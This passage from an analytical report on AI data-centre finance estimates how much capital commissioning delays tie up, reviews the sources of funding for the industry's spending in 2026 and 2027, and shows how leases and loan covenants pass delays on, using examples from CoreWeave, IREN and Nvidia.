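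The company still has to pay interest and running costs during the delay. Cape Fear Advisors reports that IREN borrows at about 7.1% for its Microsoft site and at 9% for customers without investment-grade ratings. At those rates, six months' interest on $39.5 billion is $1.4–1.8 billion. Half the electricity bill and the other running costs add $0.7 billion. The company needs about $42 billion in all to start the second site on schedule, or $45 billion if it had also planned to spend the first site's income on the second.

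So the same fault at the same site creates a need for $5.5 billion in cash at one company and $42 billion at another. The second company will still receive nearly all of that money when the site opens, but it has to pay its builders before then.

| Over six months | Builds from its own funds | Reuses short-term loans |
|---|---|---|
| Money not released for the next site | none | $39.5bn |
| Income missed, allowing for costs that continue | $5.5bn | $5.5bn, if already budgeted |
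| Bills to pay without any income | included above | $2.1–2.5bn, if the income wasn't budgeted |
| Total | about $5.5bn | $42–45bn |

For a company that builds one of these sites a year, the formula for tied-up capital gives $19.8 billion, which is an average over the year. The company in the example is short $39.5 billion for six months and nothing for the other six. Across a large industry, these swings mostly cancel out. A trillion dollars a year buys about 25 such sites, and if each is six months late, 12 or 13 will be delayed at any given time. Together they tie up about $500 billion, as the formula predicts.

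When a delay happens matters as much as how long it lasts. If the company had learned that a transformer would be late before it paid for the racks, it could have left only the $12.7 billion site idle, less than a third of the total. A delay in commissioning is so expensive because the company has already paid for the racks by then.

A delay would affect a similar sum at SpaceX, which closed about $40 billion of debt financing in October, mostly for GPUs that it expects to switch on in early 2027, as Faisal reports. Interest can be heavy even when most of the machines are working. CoreWeave paid $846 million in net interest in the third quarter of 2026, or 23% of its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026).

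### What idle chips lose

Chips also lose value as better ones arrive. This reduces what the owner can earn or borrow later, but the totals above exclude it because it isn't a cash payment.

Companies spread the cost of chips over their expected life. Google and CoreWeave use six years, Amazon five, Meta four to five, and Microsoft two to six, according to 财联社. If the $26.8 billion of computing equipment in the example lasts six years from delivery, six idle months use up $2.2 billion of its value, or $4.5 billion if it lasts three years. The loss may not appear in the owner's accounts at the time, because companies normally start depreciating equipment only when it's ready for use.

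Epoch AI's broader estimate includes everything it costs a hyperscaler to own and run a gigawatt of IT equipment, including a return on the money invested. The total is about $8.5 billion a year, rising to $13 billion if the chips last three years and falling to $7 billion if they last seven. In the main case, leaving that gigawatt idle for half a year would therefore waste roughly $4 billion, after subtracting the savings on electricity.

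New generations of chips can quickly make old ones poor value. By Bernstein's figures, a Vera Rubin rack costs 1.8 times as much as a rack of Nvidia's earlier GB200, and 华尔街见闻 reports that it does 3.5 times as many low-precision calculations per second as the previous generation. A buyer therefore gets nearly twice as much computing for each dollar spent on racks. An owner whose older racks have sat unused for six months has to compete with buyers of the new ones.

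Lately, though, older chips have held their value well. Cape Fear Advisors reports that CoreWeave told investors its prices had risen by about 25% across its GPU types in July, and that it renewed a contract for Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, for three years on terms that customers normally get for one year. While rents are rising, an owner who starts late may sign a better contract, but an owner who signed before the delay won't benefit. In both cases, the owner can't use future rent to pay the interest due during the delay.

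The customer's contract partly determines how much of the loss is permanent. If the contract runs for five years from the day the site opens, the owner collects the missing six months of income at the end. If it ends on a fixed date, the owner loses that income unless someone rents the chips afterwards.

### When the total reaches hundreds of billions

The table applies both formulas to annual spending of $1 trillion, for different delays, shares of the spending that are late, and yields. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

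| Delay | Share of spending that is late | Extra tied-up capital | Delayed receipts, 15% yield | Delayed receipts, 30% yield | Delayed receipts, 80% yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 100% | 83 | 13 | 25 | 67 |
| 3 months | 25% | 63 | 9 | 19 | 50 |
| 3 months | 50% | 125 | 19 | 38 | 100 |
| 3 months | 100% | 250 | 38 | 75 | 200 |
| 6 months | 50% | 250 | 38 | 75 | 200 |
| 6 months | 100% | 500 | 75 | 150 | 400 |

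If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, tied-up capital reaches that amount with an average delay of 2.4 months across all spending, or nearly five months across half of it. Delayed receipts reach it with an eight-month delay across all spending at a 30% yield. A three-month delay would be enough only at a yield of about 80%, which is far-fetched for the whole industry because one year's construction would have to bring in $800 billion a year after running costs.

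Musk's figure therefore depends on how much of the industry builds with money it expects to reuse. Suppose such companies account for a third of all spending, and the rest build from their own funds at a 30% yield. This split is only a guess. A delay of "a few months" could then require about $133 billion if it lasted three months, or $200 billion if it lasted four and a half.

The estimate behind Musk's 15 GW claim implied abnormal delays averaging nearly two and a half months in 2027. Delays of that length would tie up about $200 billion, the smallest amount consistent with his words. Across the forecaster's range, the average delay ran from about three weeks, which would tie up less than $60 billion, to nearly four months, which would tie up a little over $300 billion. Under SemiAnalysis's forecast, the amount would be close to zero.

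The cost of the idle chips gives another estimate of the cash absorbed. At the middle of the forecaster's range, abnormal delays leave about 9.5 GW of chips idle. Those chips would cost $210–255 billion at Bernstein's prices, which exclude the site and run from $21.9 billion a gigawatt for Jalapeno to $26.8 billion for Vera Rubin. This estimate doesn't independently confirm the earlier one, because both rely on the same guess about how much capacity will open.

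Bernstein's shipment forecasts are also hard to reconcile with total spending. It expects suppliers to ship 35.5 GW of AI equipment in 2026 and 43.3 GW in 2027, according to 财联社. At Bernstein's own prices, the 2026 equipment would cost between $780 billion and $950 billion, leaving little of that year's nearly $1 trillion in spending for buildings, power and cooling. Either the industry is shipping fewer gigawatts than Bernstein thinks, a typical gigawatt costs less, or total spending is higher. Estimates that multiply idle gigawatts by a price, as the last paragraph did, may well be too high for this reason.

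Musk also used the word "incremental", which matters because much equipment is idle even when nothing goes wrong. According to 中国证券报, Nvidia puts the normal time to set up equipment on site at six months. If computing equipment takes about two-thirds of AI spending, as it does at Bernstein's site, the industry already has around $340 billion in machines being installed. Companies have presumably planned for that, so only the additional delay would surprise them.

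### Paying later and ordering later

A company can reduce its need for cash by paying its suppliers later. In the six-month example, suppose the supplier of the racks agrees to wait three months for its $26.8 billion. For the first three months, only the $12.7 billion spent on the site is tied up, so the average amount tied up over the six months falls from $39.5 billion to about $26 billion. Across an industry that spends $1 trillion a year, each extra month of credit on computing equipment reduces the cash buyers need by about $57 billion.

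It also withholds $57 billion from the suppliers. Nvidia and the server makers have to pay for memory, manufacturing and assembly, so someone must still finance the machines. Vendor financing works if the supplier has more spare cash than the customer, which is probably true of Nvidia but much less certain for a company that assembles servers on a thin margin.

On 1 July 2026, Nvidia also introduced an arrangement in which it takes a recurring share of what AI clouds earn (Futurum Group, *NVIDIA DSX Promises More Revenue per Gigawatt. Who Actually Captures It?*, 2026). If this share replaces part of the purchase price, the customer owes less while its chips are idle, and Nvidia also has to wait for its money. The arrangement doesn't help a customer whose site is late if the share comes on top of the full price.

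Customers can provide the cash instead. Under IREN's recent contracts, customers pay 45–55% of the cost of the GPUs in advance, up from about a third under its Microsoft contract, according to Cape Fear Advisors. In the example, an advance covering a third of the cost of the computing equipment would be $8.9 billion, and one covering half would be $13.4 billion. CoreWeave received $2.1 billion in customer advances in the third quarter, more than its operations brought in, and it expects $9 billion in prepayments. It needs the money to cover a gap in its free cash flow, which Global Data Center Hub estimates at $7.5 billion.

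By the formula, a delay of about three months could use up CoreWeave's $9 billion. EconoTimes reports that CoreWeave plans capital expenditure of $37–39 billion in 2026, or a little over $3 billion a month. If all its new equipment were three months late and it kept buying at the same rate, the delay would tie up another $9.5 billion.

Opening a site in stages also reduces the cash a delay absorbs. Epoch AI tracks separate dates for when a large site first gets power and when it reaches a gigawatt, and the owner may be able to rent out the first buildings long before the last one is ready. If half of the example site opens on time, every figure for the delay is roughly halved.

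Nvidia's answer is to do more of the work before delivery. The product Huang introduced in Berlin, DSX POD, packs computing equipment and its supporting systems into transportable containers, which suppliers assemble and test in a factory. Nvidia says this can cut the work on site from six months to as little as 14 days. It won't help many projects in 2027. Deliveries begin early that year, and the short installation time requires the site's power, cooling and network to be ready, which many sites lack. Assembling a container in a factory also takes time, so the buyer saves cash only if it doesn't have to pay until the container leaves.

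The most effective remedy is to postpone the next order. If a company learns that its sites are running three months late and delays its next purchases by three months too, it stops accumulating machines it can't use. It still has money in unfinished buildings, but it doesn't need to borrow for chips that would sit in a warehouse. This works only if the supplier lets it change the order, and a company that has waited a year for scarce chips may be afraid to lose its place in the queue.

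If every buyer did this, a three-month delay would tie up about $80 billion instead of $250 billion. Nvidia and other suppliers would sell $170 billion less that year.

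## What the build-out costs and who pays for it

Musk ended his post by asking where hundreds of billions of extra dollars would come from. Lenders and shareholders would have to supply the money, and they are already paying for a lot of construction. How much more they could provide depends on how much the industry will need from them in 2027 even if every site opens on time.

### Competing totals for 2026

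Estimates of the year's spending in coverage of Musk's warning ranged from $521 billion to nearly $1 trillion, mainly because they included different companies and items.

The lowest forecast, $521 billion, comes from the research firm IDC, as reported by 财联社. IDC's figures for AI infrastructure have traditionally covered servers and storage, but not land, buildings or power. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* that computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus. If that share holds worldwide, IDC's forecast implies total spending of about $780 billion.

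The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that five large technology companies had capital expenditure of over $400 billion in 2025, and expected 75% more in 2026, or a little over $700 billion. That forecast already looks too low. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) added up the companies' own guidance at the end of October and got $720–740 billion for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone. Van Nieuwerburgh expects more than $800 billion with Oracle included.

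TrendForce, another research firm, also includes China's ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. It forecasts capital spending of $957 billion for all nine companies, up 106% from 2025, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Faisal credits the figure of nearly $1 trillion to Goldman Sachs, but TrendForce's forecast is close enough to support it.

| Who made the estimate | What it counts | 2026 |
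|---|---|---|
| IDC, in 财联社 | AI servers and storage | $521bn |
| IEA, in 财联社 | Capital expenditure of five technology companies | over $700bn |
| The companies themselves, in Fitzgerald | Capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | $720–740bn |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | The same four and Oracle | over $800bn |
| TrendForce, in Telecompaper | The same five and four Chinese companies | $957bn |
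| Goldman Sachs, in Faisal | AI capital expenditure | nearly $1tn |

TrendForce's total includes some spending unrelated to AI. Amazon, for example, also builds warehouses, and its cloud business accounted for only $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent in the third quarter. But the total leaves out the neoclouds, SpaceX and the developers who build data centres to lease to others. These errors partly cancel out, so $1 trillion is a fair round number for 2026.

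TrendForce expects the nine companies it tracks to spend over $1.5 trillion in 2027, the year Musk was writing about, which is 60% more than in 2026. Some of that increase will buy no extra computing, because more expensive components are raising the price of a rack, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). The companies have been vague about their plans. Amazon told investors it would spend "meaningfully more", and Google said its spending would "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four American companies will probably spend $1 trillion between them.

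At $1.5 trillion of spending a year, each month of delay across the industry ties up $125 billion, compared with $83 billion at the 2026 rate. If Musk's "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion of tied-up capital, the average delay needed to reach it would be 1.6 months, compared with 2.4 months at the 2026 rate.

### What the $600 billion of debt covers

Faisal writes that nearly $600 billion of AI-related debt issuance backed the year's spending, and credits Goldman Sachs without naming a report. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) puts the figure at $599 billion but calls it only "a market estimate". Both figures very likely come from Goldman, because it has published a running count. That count had reached $489 billion by 22 July, according to 中财网's *AI债务发行爆棚 科技巨头2026年已达4890亿美元* (2026).

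The number covers only debt, not money that companies raised by selling shares. It includes many borrowers besides the hyperscalers, which directly issued only about 40% of the July total. It measures new borrowing since January rather than the total the industry owes, and some of the new debt may have replaced old debt.

Free Press Journal's *Investors Urged To Remain Selective In 2027* (2026) reports that Goldman's asset-management arm, in its outlook for 2027, projects global AI investment of $1.8 trillion and related debt issuance of more than $600 billion. The story doesn't say which year the debt figure covers. It appeared ten days after Faisal's, so it probably isn't the source of Faisal's $600 billion figure.

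The Federal Reserve's count is higher, at more than $680 billion by October. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this with $130 billion for all of 2023. According to EconoTimes, the Fed counts public bonds and those sold under Rule 144A, which lets companies sell bonds to large institutions without registering them publicly. The Fed leaves out private placements arranged directly with a few investors. Its total is still higher than Goldman's, so it probably defines AI debt more broadly.

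Goldman's figures also offer weak evidence that companies other than the hyperscalers almost stopped borrowing between late July and November, which is close to what Musk claimed on 25 October. Goldman's total rose by about $110 billion in that time. Over roughly the same period, bonds issued by the hyperscalers rose by about $100 billion, from some $196 billion (40% of the July total) to the $296 billion that 东方财富网 reported on 8 November. But SpaceX alone closed about $40 billion of debt in October, so either Goldman didn't count that deal or it groups the companies differently in its two reports.

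### Cash from the companies' own operations

The largest companies still pay for most of their construction from what they earn, but Van Nieuwerburgh expects that in 2026 the five American hyperscalers' capital expenditure will exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time.

Fitzgerald calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had $62 billion of free cash flow over the twelve months to September, down from $151 billion over the twelve months to June and $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, their cash capital expenditure rose 108% from a year before while their operating cash flow grew only 10.4%, according to the Chinese broker China Securities in 中金在线's *中信建投：AI算力投入与商业化形成联动 继续看好网安、国产GPU及SaaS* (2026). Their combined free cash flow for the quarter was minus $25 billion, and only Microsoft covered its own spending.

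Fitzgerald's twelve-month total fell by $88 billion when the third quarter of 2026 replaced that of 2025, so free cash flow in the earlier quarter must have been about $63 billion. Given the two growth rates, the four companies must have taken in about $177 billion from operations in the latest quarter, an annual rate of roughly $710 billion, and spent about $202 billion.

The companies' operating cash flow is by far their largest source of money, and they pay no interest on it. But it can't grow as fast as the spending, and shareholders expect some of it to go to dividends and share buybacks. Google's free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion for the quarter somewhat exaggerates the problem, because it includes a European fine and a build-up of inventory for selling its own AI chips.

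### Bonds from the strongest borrowers

Companies with investment-grade ratings (BBB- or higher) can sell bonds to pension funds, insurers and other cautious investors. EconoTimes puts investment-grade AI-related bonds at about $368 billion in 2026. Most came from the hyperscalers, and 东方财富网 reports that five of them sold $67 billion in one week.

The four companies had to pay a little extra to sell these bonds. When a company sells a lot of bonds at once, it usually offers a higher yield than its existing bonds pay. Goldman found that this premium had reached as much as 18 basis points (0.18 percentage points) on AI deals. On the whole $67 billion, that would cost only $120 million a year, which the four companies earn from operations in about an hour and a half, though 东方财富网 calls the premium close to junk-bond levels.

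Bond funding is limited more by investors' need to diversify than by the price of borrowing. According to Fed figures reported by Lichtenberg, AI accounted for about 31% of investment-grade bonds from non-financial companies in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023. The blog post *Portents Of Doom* (2026) quotes a higher estimate by Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, that AI made up "nearly half" of all investment-grade issuance. The Fed's figure is safer to use. Slok's total should include banks' bonds, which the Fed's excludes. Adding those would normally lower AI's share, so he must be counting many more companies as AI borrowers.

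### Riskier bonds and bank loans

Borrowers rated below investment grade sell high-yield bonds or take out loans. EconoTimes puts AI debt at $570–680 billion, including high-yield bonds. Subtracting the investment-grade part leaves roughly $200–310 billion for high-yield bonds and anything else included in those totals.

This money is far more expensive. IREN, the neocloud in the earlier examples, pays 9% when its customer lacks an investment-grade rating. Even a company with a good rating can lose investors' trust. *Oracle rekindles the data center debt risks* (Peck, 2026) reported that Oracle's bonds due in 2055 traded at 77 cents on the dollar in September. Long-term bonds also lose value when interest rates rise generally, so doubts about Oracle don't explain the whole discount.

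Banks provide much of the construction money. Peck gives the example of a data centre in New Mexico that Oracle has agreed to lease. About 20 banks lent its developers some $18 billion in 2025. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that the largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to big technology firms, data-centre developers, special-purpose companies, private lenders and the utilities involved. That money may not all be for data centres, since utilities and private lenders have many other uses for it. But a bank's risk managers will look at the whole amount before they approve another AI loan.

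### Private lenders and asset-backed securities

Private credit means loans from investment funds rather than banks or the public bond market. 中财网 reports that private-market deals for data centres came to nearly $200 billion between early 2025 and July 2026, or about $11 billion a month. Private lenders can accept unusual projects that bond investors would reject, but they charge more.

Business development companies, funds that lend mostly to mid-sized firms, may have less to lend in 2027. Their prices have fallen lately. Investors are withdrawing more than they put in, and the funds are limiting withdrawals, according to the Fed's findings in 第一财经's *美联储重磅报告* (2026). A fund that has to keep cash to repay departing investors is unlikely to rescue a data centre that is behind schedule.

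Developers can also borrow against a data centre itself by putting it into a separate company, which issues debt and repays it with the tenant's rent. Meta, for example, owns 20% of such projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion, Fitzgerald reports, and will start paying rent in 2028 and 2029. The other owners and their lenders therefore have to provide about $33 billion.

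In a securitisation, the issuer divides the debt into slices. Investors in the safest slice get paid first, and those in the riskiest lose money first if the rent falls short. Lichtenberg says high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier slices. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that the same methods are spreading from buildings to chips, which are worse collateral because they lose value quickly.

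Repaying all this debt depends on the tenant's payments. When Oracle sent the New Mexico developer a notice reserving the right to delay its payments, investors demanded much higher yields on notes for other data centres with Oracle as a tenant, though yields fell back somewhat the same day. A few more such notices could make new notes hard to sell.

### Selling shares

The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 19 November. That raised about $81 billion, even though the stock market was falling steeply that week. Fortune reported that the shares then fell below the offer price, but by 4 December stood about 45% above it.

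If the company received all $81 billion, the money would cover one month of the nine cloud companies' spending. Anthropic rents much of its computing, so a large part of the money would reach data centre owners as rent. Anthropic could also pay them in advance, which would help directly with a delay. Selling shares has a big advantage over borrowing for this purpose, because the company owes no interest while it waits, but existing shareholders end up owning a smaller part of the company.

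Investors can probably absorb more new shares. Goldman argued in July that buybacks would outweigh even a record amount of new American shares, according to Newsquawk's *Goldman Sachs sees earnings growth driving S&P 500 higher*, so companies as a whole would still return more money to shareholders than they took from them. But CoreWeave, whose shares had just fallen sharply, would have to sell a much larger stake to raise a useful sum than Anthropic, which is among the most sought-after companies in the industry.

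### Sovereign funds

Governments with large savings, particularly in the Gulf and Singapore, invest mainly through shares and partnerships, so much of their money is already counted in the other totals and is hard to estimate separately for 2026.

Sovereign funds' largest deals can also be a misleading guide to how much new construction they finance. In October 2025, a group that included Abu Dhabi's investment company MGX and the asset manager BlackRock agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion. Most of the price in such a deal goes to the previous owners, who may not use it to build anything. The funds' main strength in a cash shortage is that they have no depositors to repay and rarely need their money back quickly.

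### The gap in 2027 before any delay

The four American companies will have about $780 billion in operating cash flow in 2027 if it grows by another 10%, and $850 billion if it grows by 20%. The table subtracts both amounts from several forecasts of their 2027 spending, which apply different growth rates to the 2026 figure of $730 billion. Newsquawk reports that analysts expected spending to grow by 22% and that Goldman thought 45% was possible. The 60% rate is TrendForce's forecast for all nine companies, applied here to these four.

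| Spending in 2027 | Amount | Gap if cash flow grows 10% | Gap if cash flow grows 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up 22% | $890bn | $110bn | $40bn |
| Fitzgerald's estimate | $1,000bn | $220bn | $150bn |
| Up 45% | $1,060bn | $280bn | $210bn |
| Up 60% | $1,170bn | $390bn | $320bn |

In TrendForce's scenario, Oracle and the four Chinese companies would spend another $360 billion. If they can cover half of that themselves, which is only a guess, the nine companies together would need $500–570 billion in outside funding. The neoclouds and developers would need more.

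This method tends to give too low a figure. By the same subtraction, the four companies needed only about $20 billion in 2026, yet the five hyperscalers sold $296 billion of bonds. They also had to repay old debt and pay dividends, and some bought stakes in AI developers. They presumably still hold some of the money to spend in 2027.

A delay would add to this. The earlier calculation assumed that a third of spending depends on reusing short-term loans and that the rest earns a 30% yield. Under the same assumptions, a three-month delay would cost $200 billion at $1.5 trillion of spending a year. If all spending depended on reused loans, the delays implied by Musk's 15 GW estimate would tie up about $300 billion. In total, the nine companies and their landlords might need $700–870 billion of outside money in 2027. Goldman and the Fed counted $600–680 billion of debt in 2026, including the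 neoclouds' debt. In Musk's scenario, the industry would therefore have to beat its borrowing record by a wide margin, partly to pay for machines that don't work yet.

### The case that lenders can provide it

Bond investors don't yet behave as if money were short. The spread, which is the gap between the yields on corporate and government bonds, widens when investors worry about being repaid. 第一财经 reports that the Fed found corporate spreads were still below their long-run medians. Spreads on investment-grade bonds had hardly changed since the spring, and those on high-yield bonds had risen only slightly. The Fed's data end on 28 October, before the worst of the fall in share prices.

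The strongest companies could also borrow much more. Fed Governor Michael Barr said the debt on the balance sheets of seven large AI firms would pass $800 billion by the end of 2026, though EconoTimes says it had already done so by the middle of the year. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone generate nearly that much operating cash flow every year, so if the seven firms doubled their debt, it would equal only a little over two years of those four companies' cash flow. At the pace of early November, the hyperscalers could raise $200 billion in three weeks, though no one expects investors to keep that up. Asked about its spending, Amazon told analysts that it could fund its plan.

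A delay can also save money. Microsoft cut its expected spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering data-centre capacity. A tenant doesn't start paying for a building until it is ready, though the developer still has to pay for construction. For the largest companies, some delays therefore reduce the need for cash just when Musk expects it to jump.

### The case that they can't

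Hyperscalers' reported debt leaves out most of what they have promised to pay. The Fed found that seven companies had signed more than $1 trillion of leases that hadn't yet begun. They had also taken on over $2 trillion of guarantees and contracts that require them to pay whether or not they use what they ordered. Google alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, more than four years of its current capital expenditure. The Bank of England estimates that the hyperscalers' commitments, including debt, total just over $4 trillion. These sums fall due over many years, and the Fed warns against comparing them directly with debt. But a lender deciding whether Google can afford another bond still has to consider them.

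Investors also try not to depend too heavily on one borrower or industry. A diversified American mutual fund, for example, must keep most of its assets in holdings of no more than 5% each. If $368 billion of AI bonds made up 31% of non-financial investment-grade issuance, other companies issued about $820 billion. Another $200 billion of AI bonds would raise AI's share to 41%, and $300 billion would raise it to 45%. Many buyers would want a higher yield to hold that much, and some would reach their limits and stop buying. Goldman's asset managers note in their outlook that the same investors may also be exposed to AI through shares and private funds.

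Lenders are getting nervous. In the Fed's autumn survey of 23 banks, funds and other market participants, 87% named AI as a serious risk to the financial system, up from 50% in May. Goldman thought spreads were more likely to widen than narrow before December. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warns in its 2026 annual report, quoted in *Portents Of Doom*, that disappointing returns could cause a "sudden pullback in financing". Barr worries that investors can't see who holds the risk, which makes them more likely to sell everything at once. Widespread commissioning failures could trigger such a sell-off even if every chip were sold in advance, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a project is bad or just late.

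The second case is more convincing for the companies that would need the money most. Lenders can probably provide another $200–300 billion to the hyperscalers, at a somewhat higher price. They seem much less willing to lend to a neocloud whose only site is behind schedule, and the private funds that used to help such companies are short of cash themselves.

Hyperscalers can help weaker companies get financing. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that the leading AI developers already rely on the hyperscalers' creditworthiness, because lenders finance a data centre more readily when a strong company has signed the lease. A hyperscaler could likewise guarantee a late neocloud's debt or pay the neocloud in advance. It would have good reason to do so if it needed the computing capacity, because little data-centre space is vacant in the main American markets.

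## How contracts and loans pass a delay on

When a data centre opens late, contracts determine who bears the financial strain. It is usually the cloud company, because its customer pays only for computing that works, while its lenders and suppliers expect payment on fixed dates.

### Who pays whom

A typical project involves six kinds of company, though one company can fill several of the roles.

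| Company | What it supplies | Who pays it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | AI products | Its users | As they use the products |
| Cloud company | Use of working chips | The AI developer | Usually monthly, once the chips pass their tests |
| Data-centre owner | A building with power and cooling | The cloud company | Monthly, from handover |
| Builder | Construction | The data-centre owner | In stages, as it finishes the work |
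| Chip supplier | Servers | The cloud company | On delivery or some weeks later |
| Lender | Loans to the owner and the cloud company | Both borrowers | Interest from the start, principal from a fixed date |

If the building is late, its owner collects no rent but still owes interest to its bank. If the building is on time but the chips fail their tests, the owner collects its rent and the chip supplier keeps its money, but the cloud company has no income to pay either of them.

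### What the contracts say about delay

Rent normally starts at handover, so when a landlord delivers a building late, the tenant's rent is delayed along with its income from the site. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave had signed $38.5 billion of leases that hadn't yet begun, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. But for sites with 378 megawatts of power, it agreed to payments that depend on the landlord's construction costs and can fall due before the building is finished. At another site, of 393 megawatts, the rent also rises with construction costs, up to a limit. CoreWeave expects to pay between $13.5 billion and $14.4 billion there over sixteen years, depending on those costs.

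Customers can often claim credits when a cloud company is late, and cancel if the delay lasts too long. Microsoft's contract with Nebius, worth up to $17.4 billion, covers nine batches of GPUs. Microsoft can cancel any batch that Nebius delivers late, according to The Energy Mag's *Microsoft Committed $7 Billion Upfront in Nebius AI Deal* (2026). Nebius first gets a grace period and can keep the order by offering capacity elsewhere, so one late building doesn't endanger the whole contract.

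Lenders release most construction and equipment loans in stages, as the builder finishes work or the chips arrive. When CoreWeave announced its $8.5 billion loan of March 2026, it said it could borrow the full amount only as the equipment reached "stabilization". A late site therefore limits a company's credit when it needs more. The right to borrow also expires. CoreWeave could draw on an earlier $2.6 billion loan only until July 2026, and it had used $340 million of it by the end of 2025.

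A developer collects no rent during construction, so the lender often sets aside part of the loan as a reserve to pay the interest. The site and building for a 110-megawatt data centre would cost about $1.4 billion at Bernstein's prices. If a bank lends 80% of that at 8%, the interest is about $7 million a month. A reserve that covers three months of interest beyond the planned completion date would run out halfway through a six-month delay, and the developer would have to find another $22 million.

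Most developers could manage that. Repaying the construction loan itself is much harder, because long-term lenders usually won't replace it until the tenant has accepted the building. If the construction loan falls due first and the bank won't extend it, the developer must repay $1.1 billion it doesn't have.

The debt market may also change during a delay. *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Michael Parekh, 2026) shows that global AI debt issuance fell from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September. A developer that planned to refinance in June but was not ready until September would probably have paid more, if it could find a lender at all.

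Many lenders ask for a completion guarantee, in which a stronger company promises to pay whatever is needed to finish the project. CoreWeave has made a limited promise of this kind to a joint venture building a data centre in New Jersey. It owns only 15% of the venture but may have to put in up to $200 million if the venture can't raise enough money elsewhere.

Guarantees on chip loans vary widely. CoreWeave fully guarantees the $2.6 billion loan mentioned above, so its lenders can pursue the whole company if the project fails to pay. It guarantees repayment of the March 2026 loan only after specified "bad acts", so those lenders bear more of the risk of a late site. They still charged only 2.25 percentage points over SOFR, a benchmark interest rate. In August, lenders charged 5.5 points on a loan that CoreWeave did guarantee, as CoreWeave reported. The contracts behind the March loan were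 stronger, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026). Lenders evidently valued a reliable customer more than a guarantee from CoreWeave.

Delay-in-start-up insurance typically replaces lost income when physical damage, such as a fire, holds up the opening. It usually won't pay for the more common delays caused by a late utility or transformer factory. Insurers are still exposed, and Hoffman (2026), in *AI's financial Jenga towers start to wobble*, warns that one failure in the mix of loans, policies and milestone payments can cause losses for both them and investors.

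### What happened when CoreWeave was late

When an outside developer delayed CoreWeave in late 2025, the affected customer agreed to push back both the delivery dates and the end of the contract, Fortune (2025) reported. CoreWeave kept the contract's full value, so the $100–200 million it cut from that year's revenue forecast was postponed.

CoreWeave's annual report suggests that it kept buying equipment despite the delay, even though it cut its target for 2025 capital expenditure by about 40%, to $12–14 billion, according to Alpha Spread's *Q3-2025 Earnings Call* (2025). Before depreciation, its property and equipment grew by $21.1 billion over the year, about what the company had planned before the cut. Construction in progress, meaning assets not yet in service, made up $6.2 billion of that growth, and the lower target apparently excluded it. Some of those assets would have been out of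 service even without a delay, but the apparent saving looks a lot like the idle equipment Musk described a year later.

Suppliers seem to have financed part of the delay by waiting for payment. CoreWeave's accrued purchases, roughly what it had received but not yet paid for, rose from $106 million to $5.2 billion during 2025. Such bills normally fall due within weeks or months, so they can cover only a short delay.

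On 31 December 2025, CoreWeave's lenders also changed the terms of the $2.6 billion loan. The loan pays for equipment to serve OpenAI, according to the lenders' law firm, Latham & Watkins (2025). CoreWeave's *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2026) doesn't explain the change, but the most likely reason is a late site. The amendment requires monthly updates, which CoreWeave must try to have a construction consultant confirm, and it refers to a new amendment to OpenAI's order.

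### A site that opens six months late

The terms of that amended loan are detailed enough for us to work out what a delay would do. Suppose a neocloud borrows $2.6 billion on the same terms, with every date moved forward by a year, to buy the chips for a 110-megawatt data centre. A subsidiary borrows the money and owns the chips, as at CoreWeave. The landlord hands over the building on time, and the customer is due to start using the chips on 1 January 2027. Faults in the cooling and the network delay the start until 1 July.

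The terms that matter are these:

- Every month from February 2027, the lenders check what the subsidiary billed over the last three months. The bills must come to at least 85% of the plan, but new money that the parent company puts into the subsidiary counts as well.
- The parent can use new money in this way without limit until 28 October 2027. After that, it can do so for no more than three consecutive months in any four.
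- The subsidiary starts repaying principal in April 2027 and finishes in August 2031.
- From October 2028, the subsidiary's cash flow must be at least 1.4 times its loan payments.
- The subsidiary must keep a cash reserve, which is $100 million in 2027.

The amendment compares bills from months 1 to 3 with the cash expected in months 13 to 15, which implies that OpenAI has about a year to pay each bill. The customer in the example also has about a year to pay.

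The other figures are assumptions. The neocloud plans to bill $120 million a month, or about $15 million a year per megawatt of IT power. Rent is $20 million a month, at the rate CoreWeave agreed for its 393-megawatt site. The subsidiary has drawn the whole loan, pays 9% interest (the effective rate in CoreWeave's annual report) and repays principal in equal instalments. The table excludes electricity and staff costs. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

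| 2027 | Billed to the customer | Paid to the landlord | Paid to the lenders | Three months' bills as a share of the plan | New money needed from the parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0% | 102 |
| February | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0% | 102 |
| March | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0% | 102 |
| April | 0 | 20 | 69 | 0% | 102 |
| May | 0 | 20 | 68 | 0% | 102 |
| June | 0 | 20 | 68 | 0% | 102 |
| July | 120 | 20 | 67 | 33% | 0 |
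| August | 120 | 20 | 67 | 67% | 0 |
| September | 120 | 20 | 67 | 100% | 0 |

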